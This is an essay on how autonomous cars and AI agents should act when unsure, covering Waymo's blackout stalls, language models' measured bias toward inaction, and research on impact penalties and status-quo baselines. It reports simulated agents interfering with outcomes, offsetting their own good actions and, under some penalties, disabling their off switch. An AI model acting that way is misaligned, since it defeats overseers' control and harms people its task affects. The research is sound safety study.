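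Somebody had to retrieve a Waymo car by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the blackout had begun. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel at least once spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached a Waymo representative.

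Waymo cars crossed more than four dark signals for every long stoppage, so the four-way-stop rule seems to have worked fairly well. The weakness was the default for uncertain cases, which was to ask for help and wait. For one car on an ordinary day, that default passes the idle-agent test, because help comes quickly and a short stop does little harm. In the blackout, the same stop lasted much longer and happened on streets that ambulances and fire engines needed.

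Smith, who proposed the expected condition, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the incident shows why a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Under SAE's scheme, a "level 4" car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a car just pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

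Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages. Its director of product management told city supervisors that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic signals during such outages. This should help in the next blackout, but it removes only one reason to ask for help and doesn't change what a car does by default when it is unsure. A flood or a phone network failure could create another reason, and a network failure may also prevent the cars from sending requests at all.

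A company that responds to every stranded car by making its fleet more decisive also creates a danger, because its cars will eventually proceed when they should have stopped. In the fall of 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after some drove through construction zones, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

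### When a whole fleet uses the same default

Waymo has not published enough to show how its queue behaved. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company withheld the number of stalled vehicles and a timeline from officials in January 2026, citing trade secrets. In March, it would not give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars. A hypothetical fleet can show the mechanism.

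Suppose a company runs 600 cars and employs 20 remote assistants, who each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, a car drives for 60 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about 10 a minute. If the requests are evenly spread, a car that sends one waits a minute for the answer, and about 10 cars are standing still at any time.

In a blackout, each car drives for only 15 minutes before it has to ask again. If it still waited just one minute, the fleet would send 600/16, or about 38 requests a minute, which is nearly twice what the assistants can handle. The queue grows until enough cars are stuck in it to bring the rate down to 20 a minute. If W is the number of minutes from a request to its answer, this happens when

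600 / (15 + W) = 20,

so W is 15 minutes. Each car now spends half its time waiting, and 300 cars are standing still. Requests per mile have become four times as frequent, and the number of stationary cars has grown thirtyfold.

Stationary cars can also make the delay longer. If they create jams that are harder to sort out, each request might take 90 seconds instead of 60. The assistants can then answer only about 13 requests a minute, W rises to 30 minutes and 400 cars are standing still. Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that remote assistance may work badly if it treats each car as independent.

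The single-car test is misleading because it assumes that cars become unsure independently. If they did, for reasons as unrelated as a fallen branch on one street and a confusing sign on another, the company would need only enough assistants for a typical day. But cars with the same software respond in the same way to the same event. A designer should therefore run the idle-agent test with every copy idle at once and recalculate T, because the time help takes depends on how many copies need it.

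Software agents can have the same problem. Suppose 500 agents on 500 servers each find a program like the one in the server example and write to the same overseer, who needs 10 minutes for each case. The last agent waits about 83 hours, even with the overseer working nonstop. Hiring more overseers and answering the requests with the earliest deadlines first would both help. It would help most if the overseer could give one answer that covered every case of the same kind, as Waymo now does by sending instructions to its whole fleet. A mistake in that answer would affect all 500 servers, so somebody should check it more carefully than a reply to a single agent.

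### Rules on blocking first responders

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters. The agency said that such scenes are not rare edge cases and that the inability to detect and respond to them is a functional insufficiency. It announced meetings with developers by the end of the month.

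California then passed a law, SB 1246, that penalizes robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in October in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*. The fines go up to $10,000, and requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

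Thirty minutes is a long time in an emergency. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would have exceeded the limit, but a 25-minute delay would not. The fine is also small for a large company. Other provisions may matter more. According to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, the bill the legislature passed required companies to tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure and to give first responders an on-site contact. Both requirements would shorten T when it matters most.

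A version of the bill that CalMatters summarizes also required companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That directly addresses the fleet problem, but the capacity is of little use without enough people to answer.

Outsiders will struggle to check any of this without better information. Seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their remote assistants intervene, according to his letter to NHTSA (Markey, 2026). A regulator cannot estimate T for a fleet without knowing the number of requests and how long they take to answer.

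### Language models favor inaction

Waymo's engineers deliberately made their cars wait when unsure, but a language model can acquire a preference for inaction that nobody intended. Psychologists call the human version omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to an equally or less harmful action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people.

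They ran four studies, asking models either to advise someone facing a realistic dilemma or to answer as a person would:

| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 people, representative of the US; 22 dilemmas | Models usually endorsed inaction, more than people did |
| 2 | 474 people | The same bias, plus a bias toward answering "no" |
| 3 | 491 people; everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts | Both biases again |
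| 4 | Models with and without fine-tuning | Both biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use |

The models preferred inaction in dilemmas where a moral rule conflicted with a cost-benefit calculation. They were not simply less concerned about others, since they were more altruistic than the participants in the first study's problems that set self-interest against the common good.

The bias toward "no" is easy to confuse with omission bias, because "no" usually means not acting. They can be separated by asking each question in two ways, once with "yes" meaning to act and once with "no" meaning to act. Suppose a model recommends acting in 20% of cases with the first wording and 60% with the second. The 40-point gap comes from the wording. If the cases favor acting and not acting equally often, the model's average rate of recommending action, 40%, suggests that it also has a bias toward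 inaction.

On the server, a model with a strong bias toward "no" might answer "no" to both "Should I renew the lease?" and "Should I let the lease lapse?" These answers contradict each other, so what happens to the program depends on which question the agent asks itself. Having the model predict what will happen hour by hour would be safer, because none of the possible answers to that question is a choice to do nothing that the model could favor.

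Fine-tuning is further training that turns a text-predicting model into one that behaves as an assistant. The fourth study suggests when the biases appear but does not identify which part of the training causes them. One plausible guess is that the people who rate answers during training prefer cautious ones.

The models are also old. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the preprint of the same research, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, released in 2023 and 2024. Developers have since changed their models and fine-tuning methods, so the bias could be much larger or smaller in a current model. Anyone who plans to rely on a current model should measure its bias again.

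Such measurements also need care. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about such judgments did not hold up. Cheung and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they measure the effect of wording directly, and because they found the preference for inaction in three different sets of comparisons with people.

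### Whether allowing harm is as bad as doing it

Calling the preference for inaction a bias suggests that harm from inaction matters as much as harm from action. Many moral philosophers disagree, holding that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, a view known as the doctrine of doing and allowing.

Two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot support the doctrine. In the first, rescuers can save either five people or one person elsewhere, and they save the five and let the one die. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think saving the five is permissible only in the first. Warren Quinn, another defender, argued that people would have too little say over their own bodies and lives if others were allowed to harm them whenever this did more good overall.

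Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, deny that the distinction matters in itself. James Rachels, in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other goes in planning to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man behaved no better, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. A defender of the distinction can answer that both men have such terrible motives, and rescue would have been so easy, that nothing else affects our judgment much. The distinction could still matter in Foot's cases.

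For the idle-agent test, the dispute is about w, the weight given to harm the agent allows relative to harm it does. A consequentialist sets w at 1, and a defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm sets it lower. In the highway example, stopping in the lane carried a 5% risk of a collision and reaching the shoulder carried 0.15%. Even if collisions in the lane count as allowed harm and w is one-tenth, the weighted risk of stopping in the lane is 0.5%, which is still higher than 0.15%, so the car should go to the shoulder.

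On the server, too, both sides can support pausing the program, because this protects it and burdens others little. They would disagree if the only available storage already held another program that might be a person, so that the agent could save one only by overwriting the other. A consequentialist would consider the two losses equal, and would favor overwriting one program to save two. A defender of the distinction would probably tell the agent to leave the stored program alone.

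It also isn't obvious which harms an AI merely allows. Most defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm accept that people with special responsibilities, such as parents and lifeguards, can be as guilty for failing to act as for acting. If the agent's job includes keeping the server running, letting the lease lapse looks more like neglect than like standing by. When a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance, it is an obstacle that the company put on the road. The company also decided in advance that its cars would stop in such cases, so it seems too generous to say it only allowed the obstruction.

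#### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), argue that taking the distinction between doing and allowing harm seriously could make almost every action wrong, because ordinary behavior has distant effects. Someone who drives to a store slightly delays other drivers, which changes whom those drivers meet, when their children are conceived and therefore which children exist. These changes spread through later generations. Over centuries, the trip will lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent many others.

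Suppose a trip to buy groceries causes 1,000 early deaths and prevents 1,000. A consequentialist can treat these as canceling out and judge the trip by its foreseeable effects. But if causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the total is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of having groceries cannot make up for that. Staying at home avoids this penalty, because the person only allows any deaths that follow. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible.

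Mogensen and MacAskill regard this conclusion as absurd and present it as a problem for moral theories that include a constraint against doing harm. Defenders of such theories have several possible replies:

- The constraint might cover only harm that the agent can foresee. But people can foresee that a trip will lead to some deaths, even though they cannot tell whose.
- It might exclude harm that comes about through other people's free choices. This removes many of the deaths, but probably not those from accidents and diseases.
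- The trip might be acceptable because it gives each person as much chance of a benefit as of a harm, so nobody has grounds to object beforehand. This seems the most promising of these replies, though it is hard to apply to people who will exist only if the trip takes place.

Mogensen and MacAskill suggest that defenders of the constraint should, in practice, accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future. A person who acts on that duty can expect to do far more good than harm, which could justify actions with large, unpredictable side effects.

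The argument applies fairly well to rules for AI systems. If an AI counted the distant effects of its actions, every plan would fail Byrnes's test for destruction, and understanding those effects better would only make the AI more passive. Such a test needs a limit on which effects it covers. Penalties for changing the world can also make an agent idle if the designer sets them too high.

The no-op isn't always the option with the least effect, either. A robotaxi that stops in a busy intersection changes more people's journeys than one that drives through. The agent on the server cannot know what acting or not acting will lead to in a hundred years, so those effects give it no reason to prefer either. But it knows that the disk will be blank in six hours unless it acts, and an idle-agent test should count effects of that kind.

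## Deciding what counts as the status quo

A designer who wants an agent to keep things as they are has to choose a baseline to measure change against. Researchers have proposed at least six, most of which fix a fault in an earlier proposal but have a fault of their own.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state s₀ of the world when the agent began work. The designer only has to record it and doesn't need to predict anything. This baseline gives a robot crossing a room a reason to go around a vase, because the vase was whole when the robot started.

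But many things change without the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline and either of two common deviation measures, it took the dish off the belt. Eating the dish would be a permanent change, so the agent lowered its penalty by keeping the food from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means blocking a change that people or natural processes are making when the agent's task doesn't require it.

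*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) tested an agent that was penalized for any departure from the starting state. In a room where a toy train was running around a track, the agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. An office agent penalized in the same way would have a reason to reverse every edit its colleagues made to a shared document.

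Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the part of the agent's reward that concerns side effects. If the agent could then do better than by following its default behavior, such as standing still, it has an incentive to interfere. They also trained agents to preserve their ability to carry out later tasks. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode when it had no default to compare against, and never when it had one. In an approximate version that can handle larger problems, the rates were 0.64 per episode without a default and 0.05 with one.

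### A world without the agent

To avoid penalizing changes that would have happened anyway, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. They imagine that its start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The designer also chooses a huge number of unrelated measurements, V, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any set of results:

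R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

This method compares probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes a breakfast with apricots for a capricious voter. Partly because of the apricots, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. Beforehand, Alice's chance of winning was about the same with or without the AI, so the penalty is small.

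Probabilities can also conceal harm. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. An agent could always stop the visitor, then break the vase itself in one case out of ten, and the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%. Krakovna and colleagues use a similar case to argue for comparing the agent's effects with what this particular visitor was going to do, though they don't know how to implement this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues still think probabilities are promising, because in a chaotic environment any single alternative course of events will differ greatly from the actual one. Both objections seem right, so each method still has an unsolved problem.

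The other difficulty is that people notice whether an AI is running. If it failed to start, its designers would look for the fault and try again, so a world that began without the AI would soon have one. If it does start, even a news report that it has done something could influence economic policy or later AI development. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can tell whether it is on, but that isn't possible for an agent that writes to its overseer.

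### Inaction from the start

Most later work replaces the missing agent with an idle one. The baseline at time t is the state the world would be in if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step since s₀. In a simulation, the designer can copy the starting state and run it forward with the agent idle. If the environment is chaotic, one run isn't representative. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced test environments for side effects, therefore uses the whole distribution of outcomes that could follow from inaction.

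This baseline stopped the interference in the sushi restaurant, because the customer also eats the dish when the agent does nothing. But it caused a different problem in another test. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the belt, where it would fall off the end and break, and gave the agent a reward of 50 for removing it. With several deviation measures, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so rescuing it counts as a deviation from the baseline, and putting it back removes that deviation. Offsetting is when an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions like this to return to the baseline.

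*Low impact agency* (2023) warns more generally about agents that have already made a large change, either because they had no impact penalty at the time or because something else outweighed it. Such an agent has a reason to reverse the change as far as it can, regardless of the harm this might do. For example, an agent that connected a village to a water supply last year has a reason to disconnect the village.

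### Inaction from the previous step

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of only its last action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase will stay safe if the agent does nothing more, so putting it back would be a new change and would be penalized. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, every agent with this baseline left the vase off the belt. Researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly and never penalizes inaction.

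The plain baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, the agent gets no penalty, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from that point on. They compare a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it drops it.

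*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) uses a driving example to show that rollouts do not solve the whole problem. An agent accelerates a car toward its destination, and the car will keep going at the same speed unless the agent brakes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. At the light, the collision is what will happen if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking might. Armstrong commented that this makes the penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's preferences at the light conflict with those it had when it set off.

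The baseline also fails to protect anything that inaction would destroy. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* notes that in such situations the baseline may also push agents toward inaction just when they need to act.

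### When undoing an action is right

Offsetting isn't always bad. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent should close the door, which means undoing its own action.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two inaction baselines handle the belt and the door. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for its task and loses 4 whenever the vase ends up differently from the baseline. The designer compares the outcomes once, at the end, if the baseline is inaction from the start, or after each action, using rollouts, if it is inaction from the previous step.

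| What the agent does | Penalty, inaction from the start | Penalty, inaction from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Belt: leaves the rescued vase off (wanted) | 4 | 4 |
| Belt: puts the vase back | 0 | 8 |
| Door: closes it on the way out (wanted) | 0 | 8 |
| Door: leaves it open | 4 | 4 |

When the baseline is inaction from the previous step, the agent that closes the door is penalized 4 for opening it, because leaving it open would have broken the vase, and 4 more for saving the vase. These penalties match those in the belt case. Each baseline either encourages offsetting in both cases or discourages it in both, so each gets one case wrong.

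The designer could penalize only losses. The agent's penalty would then be 4 whether or not it closed the door, so it would still have no reason to close it, and the effort of doing so would be a small reason not to. Penalizing only losses works better when the baseline is inaction from the start, because rescuing the vase adds no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. But when Krakovna and colleagues tested some loss-only measures with that baseline, the agent disabled its off switch.

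People judge the two cases differently because the tasks have different purposes. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking, so it shouldn't undo the rescue. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, and nobody wants the door to stay open or the wind to come in.

Vika suggests using inaction from the start and writing the task reward so that it protects the result. If the agent earned its 10 only for a vase that was still whole at the end, it would get 6 for leaving the vase off the belt and 0 for putting it back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

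- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore harmful side effects of the finished task.
- Many tasks have no single finished state and earn rewards along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Vika also suggests resetting the baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the new starting point. This works only if rewards are rare and each one marks a real achievement.

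#### The causal fix

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The arrows leading from the goal state show the consequences of completing the task. The agent must leave those consequences alone but may undo anything else. It can't return the vase to the belt, because the vase is unbroken as a consequence of the rescue, but it can close the door, because reaching the store didn't cause the door to be open.

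The method requires someone to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues have not extended it to tasks without a distinct goal state. The method also protects bad consequences as well as good ones. If the agent puts the rescued vase where someone could trip over it, the danger is a consequence of the rescue, and a strict version of the rule would stop the agent from moving the vase. In the server example, where the task is to remove unused programs, if the agent deleted the program and then found a backup, the rule would forbid restoring it because the program's absence is the task's intended result.

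### A policy known to be safe

Inaction can be a poor baseline in jobs that require continuous control, so Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe and use that instead. For a car, that policy might be to follow the road. Spilled coffee then counts as a side effect, because a car that follows the road doesn't crash and spill it. However, someone has to write a policy for each kind of work, which takes time and isn't always possible.

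Researchers also disagree about whether a baseline should be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent didn't cause. A commenter on Vika's post observed that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what should not. Vika replied that describing what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid. As a compromise, Turner suggested training a simpler policy that captures what normally happens and using it in place of inaction.

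The default is a better choice than a safe policy for filtering out other people's actions, since a safe policy might include taking food away from a customer who eats too much. But a designer deciding what an agent should do after concept failure needs guidance about what is safe. A default doesn't provide that guidance, and a safe policy requires someone to have already worked out what is safe.

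### Preferences visible in how people arrange things

Shah and colleagues use the starting state as evidence about what people want. Suppose a robot enters a room where Alice has been walking around and finds an intact vase in the middle. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it, so the robot can infer that she does care without anyone telling it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers the possible sets of preferences θ that Alice might have. For each set, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have led to the observed state:

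p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over every history that ends in s₀.

It then looks for the preferences that make s₀ most likely and adds them to the reward the designer specified. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice cares about vases. The vase would have survived with probability 99% if she cares and 33% if she doesn't. Seeing it intact raises the probability that she cares to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.33), or 75%.

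Unlike an impact penalty, this method can tell good side effects from bad ones. In one test, a toy train would stop without a new battery, and using a battery was irreversible. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and supplied the battery, even when its task reward didn't mention the train. Agents with impact penalties let the train stop. In another test, when the starting state included apples in a basket, the algorithm went on picking apples without any instructions. It also left the moving train alone, although Krakovna and colleagues had expected the method to cause interference in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reports that a deep-learning version behaved the same way on these tests. All of the tests used very small environments.

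The method fails when people never had to make the relevant choice. Shah and colleagues moved the vase to a place that Alice had no reason to go near. It would have survived whatever she thought of vases, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about them, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its own goal. (This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. If it was unsure, it also considered routes on which she might have broken the vase.)

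The program on the server is like the distant vase. It has survived for months, but it would also have survived if employees had forgotten about it, so its survival is almost no evidence of what they want.

### What "the same" means in a new situation

People can usually ask someone to keep things as they are without explaining further. Suppose a library owns 10,000 books and spends $10,000 a year on 500 more, at $20 each. A new manager told to "carry on as before" doesn't need to know whether this means buying the same number of books or keeping the same budget. But if the price of a book doubles, the manager can either keep to the budget and buy only 250 books or spend $20,000 to buy 500. Someone who wants to preserve the existing collection might prefer to stop buying and spend the money on repairs.

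The library can keep a level (the number of books), a trend (its growth) or a rule of operation (the budget), but it can't keep all three. The growth and the budget were compatible for years, so nobody had to say which one mattered. "Status quo" fails here in the same way "heavier than" did before Newton, even though the agent was supposed to rely on it when other concepts failed.

An agent's own actions may also be part of the status quo. Suppose an agent has cleared temporary files from a server every night for two years. If it had been idle from the start, the disk would have filled up long ago and the server would have stopped working. If the designer uses that outcome as the baseline, the working server counts as a large deviation. If the designer uses last week instead, the baseline includes the nightly cleaning, and the agent deviates from it by stopping.

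When something new has just appeared, "the status quo" can mean the situation with it or the situation before it. Until recently, the company in the server example had no programs that might be persons. One employee could say that keeping the status quo means protecting the program, because it is there now, while another could say it means going back to having no such programs. Both employees would be using the phrase in an ordinary way, but they would give the agent opposite instructions.

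Courts have faced the same difficulty. American judges often say that a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court can decide a case, is meant to preserve the status quo. Many take this to mean the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute, since otherwise one side could create a new status quo by acting before the other got to court. That definition doesn't settle disputes about new laws. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether the status quo was the situation before the legislature passed the law, after it passed but before any court had ruled, or after a lower court's ruling, and found no good general answer. In *Stenberg v. Cheker Oil* (1978), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that judges should focus on preventing irreparable injury, even if that requires changing the status quo. The same approach would suit the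 agent on the server, which could ask what would prevent a permanent loss until the overseer replies.

### Readings of "status quo" on the server

Each reading of the phrase requires a different action on the server:

| What stays the same | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| The program keeps running | Renew the lease |
| The lease ends on schedule | Let it lapse, perhaps after saving the program elsewhere |
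| Spending continues at $40 an hour | Renew the lease |
| Spending stays within what the company has approved | Let the lease lapse, or use storage the company already pays for |
| Someone can still run the program later | Pause it and save its state |
| The company has no programs that might be persons | Delete the program |

"Spending stays flat" appears in two forms because it could refer to the hourly rate or the approved total. If the company already pays $40 an hour, renewing keeps the rate constant but adds $160 to the total.

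Choosing a formal baseline doesn't avoid the problem, because different baselines favor different actions. The starting state gives the agent a reason to keep the program running, while inaction from the start gives it a reason not to. An idle agent would have let the lease lapse, so under the inaction baseline the disk is blank at hour 10, when the overseer replies. Deleting the program in the first hour leads to the same state and so incurs no penalty. A penalty on all changes would apply to renewing the lease or saving the program's state, because either leaves something that the baseline lacks. With inaction from the previous step and rollouts, deletion incurs a small penalty because the program would have run for another six hours. Its permanent loss still isn't penalized, because it would have been lost anyway, like the coffee in the car that is about to crash. An agent that also earns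 a reward for removing unused programs would probably delete it.

### Does the existing state deserve to be kept?

Even a clear status quo may not be worth preserving. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have received the gift they liked less. In a study of California electricity customers, 60.2% of those with very reliable service preferred it to five other combinations of reliability and price, while 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

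Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Attachment to a mug might not be a mistake, so the mug experiment alone doesn't prove bias. To detect it in ethical judgments, they propose the reversal test, which applies when someone thinks that either increasing or decreasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. That person has to explain why the present value is better than anything slightly higher or lower. Most possible values are not optimal in this way, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

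There are several ways to meet this demand. Evolution may have adjusted the quantity, as it probably has the size of the human heart relative to the body. Changing may cost too much, which could justify the United States keeping its system of measurement. The possible losses from a change may also outweigh the possible gains, though Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't show this, since the results could also be better than expected.

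Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test takes the disadvantages of making a change into account. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy can permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Few people would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been a poison.

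The example separates two meanings of "status quo", the current value of something and what will happen if nobody intervenes. Keeping people's intelligence at its current level requires the therapy at first, and would later require more poison. On the server, the current state is a running program, but if nobody intervenes, the disk will soon be blank.

The ordinary reversal test is also useful there. Suppose someone objects to extending the lease beyond six hours. Ending it earlier would be no better, since the program would disappear sooner. They can answer that each extra hour costs $40, which is a real reason, but it concerns money rather than respect for the existing end date. Whoever set that date wasn't thinking about the program, so the date deserves no special weight. The vase in the furnished room is different because people have had many chances to move it and have left it there.

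Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Bostrom and Ord themselves acknowledge that the test applies to quantities that can vary continuously, is less conclusive when the proposed change is large, and doesn't fully cover moral rules that are independent of consequences. Deleting a program is a large change and can't be done by degrees. The test also requires people to judge whether a change's consequences are good. After concept failure, they may be able to show that the lease date should have no special status and still not know whether losing the program would be bad.

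In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel raises the deeper objection that favoring the status quo can be fully rational. On one view Nebel discusses, it is reasonable to be biased toward valuable things that already exist. For example, someone might keep an old tree rather than replace it with a slightly better one. This view supports saving the program, which already exists and has months of memories, more than it supports keeping the lease date. But it applies only if the program is valuable, and the company may have to decide that before it can decide whether the program is a person.

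## Measuring what an action makes irreversible

A designer who has chosen a baseline still needs a deviation measure to quantify departures from it. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several measures based on lost options. An action scores worse if it leaves the agent able to reach fewer states or achieve fewer goals.

### A toolbox with ten states

The following invented example is small enough to compute these measures by hand. A robot has to clear a path blocked by a sealed toolbox. The full box is too heavy to lift, so the robot can either break the seal and unpack the three tools onto a bench, or push the box into a canal. Unpacking takes longer and reduces the robot's task reward by 2 points.

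After unpacking, the robot can hang each tool on a wall or return it to the bench, moving one tool per step. The three tools can be arranged in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Adding the sealed box and everything in the canal makes ten states. From any state except the canal, the robot can throw everything into the canal in one step. It can never repair the seal or get anything out of the canal. If it does nothing, the box stays sealed, so the sealed box is the baseline.

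Both ways of clearing the path are irreversible, but one means losing a seal and the other means losing the tools. A useful measure should distinguish between them.

### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest measure asks how hard it is to return to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y, and let γ be a discount factor of at most 1. The reachability of y from x is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve:

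R(x; y) = max E[γ^N].

If no route exists, R is 0. The unreachability of the baseline b from the current state s is then

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b).

The measure penalizes only irreversible changes when γ is 1, but at 0.9 it also penalizes changes that take time to undo. If the tools were already on the bench, hanging one on the wall would score 0.1, because taking it down takes one step.

The robot can't restore the sealed box after unpacking it or pushing it into the canal, so both actions score 1. With a penalty weight of 10, the robot loses 12 points in total by unpacking the box and 10 by pushing it into the canal. It chooses the canal, and would do so at any other weight, because the two penalties are always equal.

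Krakovna and colleagues use vases to illustrate the same fault, in which the agent's penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred than for breaking one. The fault matters most when the task requires an irreversible step. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, and after that the measure gives it no reason to protect anything else in the kitchen.

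### Relative reachability

To make the penalty depend on the size of the loss, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the single question about the baseline with a question about every state. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the whole set of states S:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S.

From the sealed box, the robot can reach all ten states. After unpacking, it can reach nine, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 1/10. From the canal it can reach only the state it is in, so the penalty is 9/10. With a weight of 10, the robot now loses 2 + 1 = 3 points for unpacking and 9 for the canal, so it unpacks the tools.

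The calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other. Ten states give 100 pairs, but a room with 20 objects that can each be in two places has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond small grids, and suggest using a representative sample of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from a different worry, that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. The correction still works if a factory robot has only gone to the wrong place in the meantime, but it comes too late if the robot has broken expensive equipment. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has told it what that goal is.

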